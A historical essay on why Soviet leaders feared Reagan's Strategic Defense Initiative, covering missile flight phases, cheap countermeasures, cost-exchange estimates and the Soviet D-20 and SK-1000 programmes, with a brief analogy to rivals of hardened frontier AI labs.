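# The Soviet Asymmetric Response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, and Cheap Counters to Hardened AI Labs

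## What was the Strategic Defense Initiative, and why did Moscow fear it?

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a US research programme on defence against nuclear missiles. President Ronald Reagan, who had Soviet missiles in mind, announced the idea in a speech on 23 March 1983. People soon nicknamed it Star Wars because many of the proposed weapons would have orbited the Earth. Soviet leaders criticised the plan within four days of the speech and continued to do so, with varying intensity, until about 1989.

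Their alarm is odd, because Soviet scientists had pointed out early on that such a shield would cost a great deal and that missile designers could probably get round it, for example with decoys or faster-burning rockets. The historian Peter Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative*, asks why Soviet leaders did not leave the Americans to waste their money. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, asked his advisers a year later, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" Yet that October, at a summit in Reykjavik, he and Reagan came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, and the talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to keep SDI in the laboratory and Reagan refused. SDI's first chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, recalls in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that this baffled him for decades, because he knew how few technical results the programme had produced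 by then.

### Missiles, retaliation and the 1972 treaty

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. In the boost phase, its engines burn for three to five minutes and it climbs as a single hot, bright target with all its warheads aboard. A small final stage then releases the warheads, along with any decoys. In the midcourse phase, these objects coast through space for roughly twenty minutes. The terminal phase starts when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere and lasts about a minute.

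A defender faces a different problem in each phase. In the boost phase there are few targets, but the defender has very little time and must reach missiles that are still over or near enemy territory, which is why SDI's planners looked to satellites. In midcourse the defender has more time but must sort through far more objects. In the terminal phase the air slows light decoys, which exposes them, but a ground-based interceptor can protect only the area around it.

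In the early 1980s neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could stop a large missile attack, so each relied on the threat of retaliation to prevent one. That threat works only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to do damage the attacker would not accept. A defence that could stop those surviving weapons would therefore weaken deterrence, whatever its builders intended.

This reasoning lay behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the two governments agreed not to build nationwide missile defences. Each could keep a small number of ground-based interceptors (one hundred at a single site, after a 1974 amendment), but neither could develop, test or deploy space-based systems. Research stayed legal, and in the 1980s officials argued at length about where research ended and development began. Gorbachev believed that limits on offensive missiles would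 have been impossible without the treaty, since a country facing a growing missile defence will want more missiles to get through it.

### What Reagan proposed

Reagan disliked relying on the threat of retaliation to keep his country safe. In *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a lecture at the conservative Heritage Foundation, Paul Lettow (2006) connects SDI with Reagan's wish to eliminate nuclear weapons. In his March 1983 speech, archived as *Reagan SDI Speech*, Reagan also took a harder line. He accused the Soviet Union of "accumulating enormous military might" for twenty years, then called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He wrote in *Foreword Written for a Report on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) that his purpose was to preserve peace while "shifting away from our current dependence upon the threat of nuclear retaliation".

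The announcement surprised most of Reagan's own national security officials, and the government planned a programme only afterwards. In the summer of 1983 a government study team, on which Yonas led the panel for beam weapons, drew up a five-year research plan costing $25 billion. Reagan formally established SDI in January 1984, with no decision to build anything. The research was meant to show whether the United States could develop and deploy an effective non-nuclear defence within 20 to 30 years, according to *The President's Strategic Defense Initiative*, Ray Caldwell's 1985 review of the early literature.

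The planners wanted several layers, so that one could catch what another missed. A paper from the period at the Reagan Library (2025) describes a boost-phase layer of thousands of small homing missiles aboard many hundreds of satellites. These "kinetic energy weapons" would have destroyed their targets by colliding with them. For the midcourse layer, SDI was also pursuing homing interceptors launched from the ground on small, fairly cheap rockets. Other researchers worked on lasers and particle beams, which would strike at or near the speed of light. Yonas's panel considered many such designs in 1983 and found that all of them needed scientific advances that nobody had yet made.

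Layers are appealing because their effects multiply. If each of three layers stopped 90 per cent of the warheads that reached it, and the layers failed independently, one warhead in a thousand would get through. Gorbachev's advisers told him the Americans thought such a system should let through that same share, 0.1 per cent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because the loss of a single sensor or a fault in shared software could cripple several layers at once.

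### Why an imperfect shield was frightening

Soviet leaders had reason to worry about even an imperfect shield, because it could be far more useful to the United States if the United States attacked first. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the Soviet Union has 5,000 warheads able to reach the United States and that an American shield can stop 500. If the Soviet Union fires first, 4,500 warheads get through. If the United States fires first and destroys nine-tenths of the Soviet force on the ground, 500 warheads are left, and the shield can stop them all. The surviving warheads would probably also arrive in a ragged sequence, launched by commanders who had lost contact with one another, making them easier to stop.

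American analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War*, a study based on internal Soviet papers, quotes a US intelligence estimate of the period. The estimate's drafters thought Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their defences against a large, intact American strike, but would see "considerable value in reducing the impact of a degraded U.S. retaliatory attack". Podvig argues that Soviet officials applied the same logic to Reagan's plan.

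They also considered SDI alongside other new American weapons. In October 1981 Reagan had announced a modernisation of US nuclear forces, including the MX and Trident II missiles and a stealth bomber, and the State Department's Office of the Historian describes SDI as complementing that programme. In late 1983 the United States began to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe, a short flight from Soviet territory. To Moscow, these programmes looked like parts of one plan, in which accurate missiles would destroy the Soviet force and a shield would stop whatever was left.

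Benjamin Lambeth (1986), a RAND Corporation analyst writing for the US Air Force in *The Soviet Union and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, thought the Soviet charge of an American first-strike policy was largely propaganda, since Congress and the public would hardly have supported such a policy. He nevertheless accepted the argument about ragged retaliation. Lambeth had only public Soviet statements and presented his account of private fears as informed speculation. His distinction is still useful, because a government can doubt that an attack is coming and yet refuse to let its retaliatory force lose its value.

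Lambeth put more weight on parity, meaning rough equality in nuclear strength. Soviet spokesmen conceded that the United States had been ahead until about 1970. Catching up had taken enormous sacrifice, and the arms agreements of 1972 had formally recognised the result. SDI threatened to undo it. Soviet leaders had pursued missile defence in the 1960s, then accepted the American argument that defences were destabilising and signed the ABM Treaty. Now the Americans were reversing that argument, and Westwick finds that this left a sense of betrayal and injured prestige. Moscow also worried about the expense. Gorbachev told colleagues before Reykjavik that a new round would be an arms race "beyond our strength".

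Soviet respect for American engineering made these fears worse. The United States had built the atomic bomb first and later surprised the Soviet Union with other weapons, including cruise missiles, so a Soviet official could reasonably hesitate to stake the country's security on a physicist's assurance that the next American idea would fail. Gorbachev's briefing papers for Reykjavik put Soviet research on space-based defence four to five years behind the American effort. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who advised him, later wrote that Soviet negotiators and military experts were convinced the Americans would deploy weapons in space by 1990. Yonas, who knew the true state of the work, calls such claims wildly exaggerated. He suspects that the Soviet arms industry inflated them to win money for its own projects, and guesses that American disinformation may also have helped.

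### Space-strike weapons

Soviet officials avoided the name SDI and spoke instead of "space-strike weapons", a term the Soviet military coined for devices able to hit targets on the ground as well as missiles in flight. Westwick argues that historians have wrongly dismissed this as rhetoric, and that fear of a new offensive weapon helps explain why the prospect of cheap countermeasures did not calm Soviet leaders. A decoy may save a warhead from a space-based laser, but it can't protect a city or a command post on the ground.

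The physics gave the idea some support. Westwick considers a 25-megawatt laser in orbit that could deliver a kilojoule to each square centimetre of a rising missile. Ignoring losses, the laser would take 0.4 seconds to do that over a one-metre square. Similar energy on the ground would be far more than enough to start fires or kill people. Designers were also discussing nuclear devices that would send their energy in a chosen direction. In one scenario, a one-kiloton explosion in high orbit would send down a microwave beam and burn out electronics over an area larger than Moscow.

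Americans had also noticed that space weapons could attack targets on the ground. Edward Teller, the physicist who helped to interest Reagan in missile defence, told him in 1982 that beam weapons in space could devastate civilian and military equipment across large areas of enemy territory. In 1985 Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, of the think tank R&D Associates, calculated how much heat orbiting lasers could put on a city, allowing for beam spread and air turbulence. They concluded that a system powerful enough for missile defence could burn a city in minutes and that only the threat of retaliation could deter its use, which meant that Reagan's alternative to deterrence would still have depended on deterrence.

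Soviet generals most feared the speed of beam weapons, which would give no warning, whereas a missile attack gave perhaps half an hour. The memory of surprise attack shaped much of the Soviet General Staff's thinking. It was also unclear how Moscow should respond, since a government that lost its communications to a microwave pulse might find it hard to justify destroying New York in return.

Gorbachev (1985) described Moscow's fear to Reagan in a letter on 10 June, archived as *Cold War*. He wrote that Washington talked of defence but was developing "a new strategic offensive weapon" that could carry out a disarming strike almost instantly. He argued that neither side could rely on "assurances of good intentions", and that each had to judge a weapon by what it could do. Secretary of State George Shultz forwarded the letter and remarked in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President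 Reagan* that at first glance it did not contain "anything particularly new".

Reagan took up the point after he and Gorbachev met in Geneva that November. In his handwritten *Letter from Ronald Reagan to Mikhail Gorbachev* (1985), dated 28 November, he granted that such matters "cannot be taken on faith", but insisted that the United States had "no intention of using its strategic defense program to gain any advantage". In his reply of 24 December, held in the Reagan Library's *U.S.S.R* (2022) folder, Gorbachev wrote that he did not doubt Reagan personally, but that a government must judge new weapons by their potential capabilities, and that only a country preparing a first strike needed a "space shield".

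By then the State Department had asked the National Academy of Sciences for technical advice. In March 1986 three physicists, Richard Muller, Charles Townes and Richard Garwin, told department officials that space-strike weapons were technically feasible but much less effective than the nuclear missiles both countries already had. Lasers were an inefficient way to start fires and could not damage missile silos. Aircraft and submarines in port were more plausible targets, and the most potent use might be to blind soldiers or civilians over wide areas. That passage troubled two referees of the paper. The physicists concluded that American negotiators could credibly deny any offensive purpose.

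Reagan made much the same argument at Reykjavik, telling Gorbachev that no weapon was faster or more reliable than a ballistic missile. The briefing was sensible engineering advice, but it did not address Gorbachev's objection. It explained why the Americans would not want to use the capability, and he had already refused to let his country's safety depend on what they wanted.

### Two ways to answer a shield

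Podvig's documents suggest that Soviet political leaders doubted they could restrain their own defence industry, which was pressing to build a large programme like SDI. Stopping the American project would have removed the industry's best argument for one.

In his December letter, Gorbachev warned that otherwise the Soviet Union would improve its nuclear forces to neutralise the shield and develop space weapons of its own, partly to defend Soviet territory. Building space weapons would be a symmetric response, which answers a rival's programme with one of the same kind. Better missiles would be an asymmetric response, which uses different and usually cheaper means to defeat or bypass the rival's programme. Podvig sorts the Soviet projects of the 1980s into these two categories.

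Rivals of frontier AI labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, may face the same choice. A lab hardens itself by making its model weights, secrets and systems harder to steal or misuse. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. If leading labs harden, rivals might turn to countermeasures as Soviet planners did. They could copy a model through its outputs, recruit insiders, or build substitutes at home. Westwick, Podvig and Yonas do not draw this comparison, and it is obviously imperfect because Soviet planners wanted to get weapons past a shield, whereas a lab's rivals want to get something out.

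## How could cheap countermeasures defeat a space-based shield?

An asymmetric response was worth choosing only if countermeasures would work and cost much less than the shield. A countermeasure is a specific device or tactic that makes a defence less effective. Velikhov and his colleagues published lists of countermeasures, which they divided into passive ones, which change the attacking force so that more of it gets through, and active ones, which damage the shield. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) reports that former Soviet officials considered these lists a good guide to official thinking.

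### The boost phase

The attacker's most effective countermeasure is to shorten the boost phase, when the missile still carries all its warheads. A missile reaches the same speed sooner if its motor burns propellant faster, and solid propellant generally burns faster than liquid. Lair and colleagues calculated burn times from the handbooks of Russian space rockets derived from Soviet missiles. The liquid-fuelled SS-18, the heaviest Soviet missile, burned for about 245 to 264 seconds, and the solid-fuelled Topol for 186. In 1990 Garwin argued that a missile only 5 per cent heavier than usual could finish its boost phase in 100 seconds. A report to the American study team of 1983 reportedly put the minimum at 60 seconds, with a loss of less than 20 per cent of the payload.

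The defender also has delays, which it can't shorten to match. Cloud may hide a missile until it is about 7 kilometres up, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, and the defender then needs another 15 to 20 seconds to work out where it is going. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) therefore has interceptors launching about 65 seconds after a liquid-fuelled missile and 45 seconds after a solid-fuelled one, with no time allowed for deciding whether to fire.

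A very fast missile might finish its boost inside the atmosphere, where some space weapons cannot reach it. Huber (1985), in *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System*, accepts this possibility but lists drawbacks: lower reliability, a heavy coating to protect against the heat of the climb, and poorer accuracy because of buffeting. The Heritage Foundation published the paper to rebut critics of SDI. Thomas Krebs, who had until recently been the Pentagon's chief analyst of Soviet space warfare, prepared it.

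A fast-burning booster still leaves the small final stage exposed while it releases its warheads one after another. In 1990, Teller and Gregory Canavan, a physicist who worked with him on missile defence, assumed that an SS-18 needed 600 seconds from launch to the last release. An interceptor achieves very little if it arrives after nine of ten warheads have gone. The attacker can still remove the period of exposure by giving every warhead its own small motor, although the motors take up weight that could have gone to warheads. Russia tested such an arrangement in 2017.

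Spinning a missile helps protect it from lasers, most of which work by heating a patch of the missile's skin until the structure fails. The spin spreads the heat around the missile's circumference, which is about three times its width, so the laser needs roughly three times as long. The 25-megawatt laser that Westwick considered would need 1.2 seconds per missile instead of 0.4. Destroying 1,400 missiles, about the number the Soviet Union had in 1985, would take it 28 minutes instead of nine, assuming no time is lost in re-aiming. Two such lasers within range could destroy that many ordinary missiles during a five-minute boost, but spinning missiles would require six.

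A coating that burns away slowly also carries off heat. The Heritage paper objects that the Americans could raise the laser's power or narrow its beam, and that X-ray lasers destroy by shock, which spinning and coatings do little to prevent. Neither spinning nor coatings would help against a metal interceptor arriving at several kilometres per second.

Soviet designers also studied a more radical change, the "modular missile". An ordinary missile has one second stage on top of the first. The designers proposed putting eight second stages on the SS-18 and between five and ten on the SS-24, a newer solid-fuelled missile. When the first stage burned out, the defender would face several rising targets instead of one, well before the warheads would normally have separated. According to the documents Podvig examined, the designers expected no significant loss of payload and a much better chance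 of getting through. Nobody built the missile, so these remained estimates, and an interceptor that hit it before the second stages separated would still have stopped all the warheads.

Attackers can also use simpler tricks, such as launching many missiles together, sending up dummy rockets among them, or programming the upper stages to swerve. To avoid arguments about feasibility, the American Physical Society's 2003 study of boost-phase defence considered only countermeasures that some country had already deployed. Even these could pose a significant challenge to the defence.

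### How burn time sets the size of the shield

The shorter a missile's burn time, the closer an interceptor must be to reach it before it burns out. As a simplified example, suppose each interceptor flies at 6 kilometres per second, the speed that most studies of SDI's later space-based interceptors assumed, and leaves its satellite 50 seconds after a missile launch. If the missile burns for 300 seconds, the interceptor has 250 seconds to reach it and can cover 1,500 kilometres. If the missile burns for 100 seconds, the interceptor has 50 seconds and can cover 300 kilometres.

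Satellites in low orbit cannot hover over a missile field. The defender has to spread interceptors around the whole Earth so that one is always close enough, and most of them are somewhere useless at any given moment. Treat each interceptor as guarding a flat disc whose radius *R* is its reach. At an altitude of 400 kilometres, the interceptors move on a sphere with a radius *r* of about 6,770 kilometres. The number needed per missile is the area of the sphere divided by the area of one disc:

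*N* = 4π*r*² / π*R*² = 4(*r*/*R*)²

If each interceptor has a reach of 1,500 kilometres, the defender needs about 80 of them. If the attacker cuts its missiles' burn time to a third, the interceptors' reach falls to 300 kilometres and the defender needs about 2,000. The number needed grows with the inverse square of reach, so a fifth of the reach requires 25 times as many interceptors.

The calculation leaves out gravity and assumes that the interceptor reaches full speed instantly. It treats curved areas as flat discs with no gaps or overlaps between them. It also ignores the difference in altitude, which is a serious omission for the fast missile. An interceptor 400 kilometres up with a reach of 300 kilometres could only just reach a missile at 100 kilometres, even from directly overhead. However, the defender does not need to guard the poles, where there are no missile fields.

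Lair and colleagues used a similar method, which Canavan and Teller had devised, to size interceptor constellations for Golden Dome, the missile defence plan that President Trump announced in 2025. They calculated that defending against four missiles with a 100-second burn would take 4,065 interceptors, or about 1,000 per missile, if the interceptors flew at 6 kilometres per second and were released after 45 seconds. The figure is below 2,000 because they covered only latitudes up to 43 degrees, which removes about a third of the area, and assumed an earlier release, which accounts for most of the remaining difference.

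The American Physical Society made a more detailed estimate for two North Korean missiles, using interceptors that accelerate gradually to 4 kilometres per second. It found that a defender would need at least 400 interceptors to counter one liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, and at least 1,600 to counter one solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds. The simple formula also shows that a shorter burn requires more interceptors, but for the same speeds and release times it gives only about 230 and 730, roughly half the Society's figures. Much of the difference arises because the formula leaves out the time an interceptor takes to accelerate and the need to strike before the engine stops.

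| Estimate | Burn time | Interceptor speed | Release after launch | Interceptors per missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified, slow missile | 300 s | 6 km/s | 50 s | about 80 |
| Simplified, fast missile | 100 s | 6 km/s | 50 s | about 2,000 |
| Lair and colleagues | 100 s | 6 km/s | 45 s | about 1,000 |
| American Physical Society, Hwasong-15 | 289 s | 4 km/s | 65 s | at least 400 |
| American Physical Society, Hwasong-18 | about 170 s | 4 km/s | 45 s | at least 1,600 |

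Giving commanders 30 seconds to decide whether to fire also increases the number of interceptors needed. The American Physical Society's estimate rises only to 500 for the Hwasong-15, but more than doubles, to 3,600, for the Hwasong-18. All these estimates are for one shot at each missile, with no spare interceptors in case of a miss.

### Midcourse and re-entry

Once the engines stop, the defender can no longer track the missile by its bright exhaust. Space has no air to slow light objects, so an inflated balloon and a heavy warhead travel along the same path at the same speed. The attacker can carry many balloons for the weight of one warhead and can also put the warhead inside a balloon.

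Supporters of SDI thought decoys were much harder to make than critics implied. The Heritage paper points out that a good decoy has to match a warhead's size, shape, motion, temperature and electromagnetic signature, because the defender would combine several kinds of sensor. Chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar, would not fool an infrared sensor. The defender might also nudge each balloon with a weak laser pulse and watch how it moved, since an empty balloon would recoil more than one with a warhead inside.

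This is a fair objection to crude decoys, but it is weaker when the warhead is also inside a balloon, because the attacker then only needs to make the balloons resemble one another. The laser test might tell them apart, but the defender would have to build another system in space, protect it, and use it on every object in the cloud during the twenty minutes of midcourse flight. Forty years of better sensors and computers have not solved this problem for the defender. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* cites the American Physical Society's finding that the present American midcourse system cannot be relied on within 15 years against more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles, partly because it is vulnerable to countermeasures.

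A manoeuvring warhead may evade an interceptor by changing course, because the interceptor heads for the point where the two are predicted to meet. Soviet engineers also worked on a gliding warhead that would spend most of its flight in the atmosphere, where it would be out of reach of interceptors designed for space and harder to detect than a warhead on a high arc.

Balloons stop being useful once the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, at about 100 kilometres. After that, the attacker has to rely mainly on manoeuvre and large numbers of warheads, though nuclear explosions could also disturb the defender's radars. The Heritage paper notes that the SS-18, which then carried 10 to 14 warheads, could have carried several dozen.

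### Attacks on the satellites

An attacker could also target the shield's satellites, which follow predictable paths, and could choose when to strike. The weapons Velikhov's group listed for this were rockets fired from the ground, powerful ground-based lasers, and space mines, which are satellites that stay near their targets and explode on command. The group wanted the rockets to burn their fuel very quickly, so that the shield would have little time to shoot them down.

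The geometry that makes the constellation so large also helps the attacker. In the simplified example, a defender facing one slow missile buys 80 interceptors but has only about one within range at launch, so the attacker needs to remove only that one. The attacker would then have to fire almost immediately, because the American Physical Society estimates that orbital motion would refill the gap in about 200 seconds.

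Huber and other supporters of the programme replied that satellites could carry armour, shoot back, or enforce a zone that no unknown object might enter. Small engines running continuously could make their orbits hard to predict, and many small satellites would be safer than a few large ones. Most importantly, they argued, an attack on the satellites would warn the United States that missiles were coming, and American forces would go on alert.

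The warning would matter a great deal in a surprise attack, but much less if the Soviet Union were retaliating, because the war would already have begun. Armour and spare fuel would make every satellite heavier and more expensive, including the many that were out of range at the crucial moment.

### What "cheap" meant

For the defender, the cost-exchange ratio is the amount it must spend to cancel each dollar the attacker spends. If that amount is more than a dollar, the attacker can keep adding weapons and the defender will fall further behind.

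Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, turned this into a test in a speech in February 1985. He said that new defences must be able to survive an attack and must be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the defence had to be cheap enough to leave the other side no incentive to try to overcome it. The test compares the cost of the next missile with the cost of the defence needed to stop it, rather than the cost of the whole shield with that of the whole missile force, because the attacker has already paid for its existing missiles.

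That test can be applied to the constellation figures. Lair and colleagues used a price of $1.3 million per interceptor, the lowest estimate they found, and thought it unlikely that anyone could achieve it. At that price, the 80 interceptors needed against a slow missile cost a little over $100 million before launch. A heavy missile with its silo and ten warheads might well cost as much, so the defence could plausibly pass. Against a fast missile, the interceptors cost $2.6 billion, and the defence fails by a wide margin.

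Canavan and Teller concluded in 1990 that their Brilliant Pebbles interceptors would be cost-effective at the margin against the SS-18. Much of that result comes from assuming a ten-minute window for interception. With 600 seconds in the simple formula, the defender needs only about 17 interceptors per missile. But the missile would have released most of its warheads by the end of that time, and Soviet designers could have shortened the window.

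Supporters of SDI also argued that a defender would not have to match extra missiles one for one. The Heritage paper cites preliminary calculations at two American weapons laboratories in which the number of satellites needed grew only with the square root of the number of missiles. In an example from the physicist Robert Jastrow, 100 satellites could counter 1,400 missiles, and 200 would be enough after the Soviet Union had built 5,600 more. If these calculations were right, building more missiles would have been a poor way for Moscow to counter the shield.

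The American Physical Society found that the number of interceptors needed rises in proportion to the number of missiles launched together. For the Hwasong-15, it estimated 400 interceptors for one missile, 1,600 for a salvo of four and 4,000 for a salvo of ten. An interceptor can strike only once, and missiles launched together each need one in range at the same time. A laser can fire repeatedly, which may explain the slower growth in the earlier calculations. If so, that slower growth would be of little help to a shield made of interceptors, which SDI's planners intended to deploy first.

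Soviet scientists argued in public that countermeasures would be cheap. The most specific Soviet figures, from official estimates in Podvig's documents, put one package, mainly anti-satellite weapons, at about 5 per cent of the cost of the Soviet ground-based missile defence programme and less than 1 per cent of the cost of a second programme for space. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the space programme included nearly all Soviet launch rockets and satellites, as well as a space station. Both figures compare a Soviet countermeasure with Soviet defences, not with the American shield.

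American analysts considered a wider range of responses. The CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) priced several in constant 1982 roubles over about ten years, assuming that the Soviet Union used its existing factories at their current rates:

| Response | Estimated cost, billion roubles |
|---|---|
| Build as many modern land-based missiles as capacity allowed, with about 11,500 warheads | 73 |
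| Build 320 bombers with 7,700 cruise missiles, which would fly under the shield | 33 |
| Build 700 to 1,200 anti-satellite interceptors, with radars | 16 to 25 |
| Place 60 nuclear space mines in high orbit | 6 |
| Convert 200 existing SS-20 missiles to attack satellites, with radars | 3 |
| Extend ground-based missile defence across the Soviet Union | 50 |

By these estimates, only some countermeasures were cheap. Building more missiles would have cost about twice what the CIA already expected Moscow to spend on the same types, and more than a Soviet defensive network of the older, ground-based kind. Attacking the satellites would have been far less expensive. Converting SS-20s would have cost so little partly because the missiles already existed and partly because the attacker would have needed to hit only the satellites overhead. The CIA did not judge whether any of these forces would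 have been effective, so the table does not show which was the best value.

The agency thought a limited response, with modest additions of several kinds, would barely affect the Soviet economy. It warned that anything much larger would compete for microelectronics and skilled labour with Gorbachev's plans to modernise industry, so it concluded that Soviet claims of a quick and cheap answer "probably understate the severity of the trade-offs".

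*The Strategic Defense Initiative in Soviet Planning and Policy* (Lambeth and Lewis, 1988) gives a lower estimate, that the Soviet Union might have to spend the equivalent of $12 billion over two decades to keep its missiles able to penetrate a network of space-based interceptors. Copying the American system could cost ten times as much or more. The estimate depends on assumed exchange rates between dollars and roubles, which were notoriously uncertain for weapons. Even $12 billion was a substantial sum, nearly the cost of re-equipping the Soviet air force with MiG-29 fighters.

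Whether that was cheap also depends on the price of the shield. In 1991 the US government's audit office put the Brilliant Pebbles part of an initial defence, with 4,600 interceptors, at $6.4 billion. At that price, the interceptors would have been cheaper than the Soviet countermeasures, but Lair and colleagues give good reasons to doubt the figure. One experimental satellite that tested some of the technology in 2007 cost about $65 million. Satellites in such a low orbit would also last only about five years, so the defender would have to buy the constellation several times in two decades.

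A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory that invented Brilliant Pebbles, found that small ground-launched weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over the interceptors they attacked. This finding went against the laboratory's own interest. However, the ratio applied only to interceptors with no defences of their own, and the anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have since tested are probably much more expensive than those in the study.

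### How strong was the case against easy countermeasures?

The Heritage paper mainly objected that critics looked at each countermeasure alone and overlooked what the attacker would give up to use it. Shielding adds weight, which leaves less room for decoys and warheads. A missile that releases its warheads inside the atmosphere escapes some space weapons, but it cannot release decoy balloons there because the air would sweep them away. Spinning the missile and coating it might defeat one kind of laser but leave it exposed to everything else. A shield with several layers and kinds of weapon would force the attacker to accept many such penalties at once.

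Countermeasures had penalties for the attacker, but some were small compared with the defender's losses. Suppose a missile gave up two of its ten warheads to finish its boost in 60 seconds. In the simplified example, an interceptor released after 50 seconds would have ten seconds to reach it and could cover 60 kilometres. By giving up a fifth of the payload, the attacker would take away the defender's chance to intercept the missile during boost. Faster missiles did not always require a special effort. The CIA found that Soviet burn times were already falling as rocket technology improved, and the Topol's successor reportedly burned much faster than the Topol.

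Time was a more serious obstacle. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could modify an existing weapon in three to five years but would need nine to twelve to develop a complex new one. A fast-burning booster would take five to seven years with a concerted effort. Podvig adds that the Soviet Union had begun replacing its missiles around 1983 and was midway through the cycle, so new features would mostly have had to wait for the next generation in the mid-1990s. If the United States had deployed an effective shield quickly, the Soviet Union could have been vulnerable for several years.

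But the shield would also have been slow to build. In 1987, American officials hoped to begin a first phase of deployment between 1992 and 1995, with lasers and other beam weapons following around the end of the decade. Even with today's far better technology, the American Physical Society expects a space-based interceptor system to take a decade or more to design and build, and about as long again to expand significantly. An attacker can watch the system being built during that time. Huber was right that Soviet designers in 1985 did not know which American weapons to prepare for, but the Americans did not yet know which they would build either, and a shorter boost phase would have helped against most of the possibilities.

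The Heritage paper's strongest argument is that even a partial shield would make a Soviet planner less confident that an attack would succeed. A shield that stopped only half the warheads would stop them more or less at random. A planner who wanted to destroy American missile silos could double or triple the number of warheads and still not know which silos would survive. Some targets would receive far more warheads than necessary and others none, so the planner might decide not to attack at all.

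That reasoning applies to a first strike, which depends on hitting particular targets. Retaliation is much less demanding because it matters far less which warheads get through. Countermeasures too unreliable for a Soviet attack on American silos could therefore have been good enough to preserve Soviet deterrence.

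## What did the Soviet Union actually decide?

In July 1985 Soviet leaders approved research on their own missile shield, although their scientists had already described cheaper ways to defeat an American one. Two years later the leaders approved two programmes of countermeasures, and work on Soviet beam weapons in space stopped.

Much of the evidence for these decisions comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an engineer who left a missile design bureau in 1974 to join the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee. He became deputy head of the department that supervised the defence industry, and he also ran its disarmament section. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* describes him as closely involved in making Soviet arms control policy. His papers, now at the Hoover Institution in California, include his own notes and copies of official documents. Podvig used them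 to reconstruct the Soviet response.

### The matching programmes

Reagan's speech had little immediate effect on Soviet weapons planning. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated arms production, planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig found none connected with the American plan. Even in 1984 the defence industry was mostly continuing older projects or copying American weapons that had nothing to do with SDI. In November 1984, for example, the leadership approved Kontakt, a rocket that a MiG-31 fighter would launch at satellites. The United States had tested a similar weapon two weeks earlier.

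By the summer of 1985 the industry had combined its proposals into a much larger plan. On 15 July the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, approved two programmes. The Ministry of Radio Industry would run D-20, which covered ground-based missile defence. The Ministry of General Machine Building, which made missiles and spacecraft, would run SK-1000, which covered space systems. The leaders wanted "a technical and technological base" by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed a multi-layered missile defence, but they did not commit to deploying anything.

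Podvig traced the origins of the main projects, and most were older than SDI:

| Project | Programme | Purpose | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | D-20 | New missile defence for Moscow | Government approval in 1978 |
| A-235 | D-20 | Successor to A-135 | Government approval in 1978 |
| S-550 | D-20 | Movable defence for especially important sites | Continued a project of the early 1960s |
| Sambo | D-20 | Metal rods to destroy warheads just above missile silos | Unclear |
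| Skif | SK-1000 | Laser in orbit to attack satellites | 1976 |
| Kaskad | SK-1000 | Interceptors in orbit to attack satellites | 1976 |
| Naryad-V | SK-1000 | Ground-launched anti-satellite interceptor | New in 1985 |
| Kamin | SK-1000 | Space mines | New in 1985 |
| Energia and Buran | SK-1000 | Heavy rocket and space shuttle | 1970s |

D-20 also funded research on large computers and on ways to tell warheads from decoys. SK-1000 included studies of beam weapons and space-strike weapons, but the ministry also added the Mir space station and nearly every Soviet rocket and satellite then in development. Podvig thinks it did so to secure more reliable access to resources. Funding for a navigation satellite, for example, was presumably easier to justify as part of the response to SDI.

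The table also shows no clear line between symmetric and asymmetric responses. Space mines and ground-launched interceptors were among the cheaper ways to attack a shield, yet the leadership approved them in the same programme as research on a Soviet shield. In July 1985 it was funding both approaches and had not yet had to choose between them.

The Soviet Union approved so much even though a commission under Velikhov had advised that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Podvig's explanation is that officials who worried about missile defences had no alternative plan to offer. Washington was also debating whether to abandon the limits in SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. To Soviet officials, arms control as a whole seemed to be falling apart, which strengthened the case for a military build-up.

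### The Skif laser

Skif was the most spectacular of these projects. Engineers at the Energia design bureau began studying it in 1976, together with Kaskad, and at first hoped to shoot down American missiles early in their flight. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Soviet Star Wars*, the Ministry of Defence decided that this was beyond Soviet technology and told the engineers to aim instead at American anti-missile satellites, which did not yet exist.

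Eight years later Skif had produced no hardware, because nobody had built a laser suitable for use in orbit. In August 1984 the ministry in charge ordered a demonstration spacecraft, Skif-D, with a laser that engineers had already tested aboard a transport aircraft. The laser produced about one megawatt, one twenty-fifth the power of the laser in Westwick's calculations, and could not have served as an anti-satellite weapon. Dwayne Day and Robert Kennedy, who wrote the Smithsonian article, believe that Reagan's speech released the money for flight hardware. Podvig found no direct evidence of this. He thinks the approaching first flight of the Energia rocket was the more likely reason, although SDI probably made lobbying easier.

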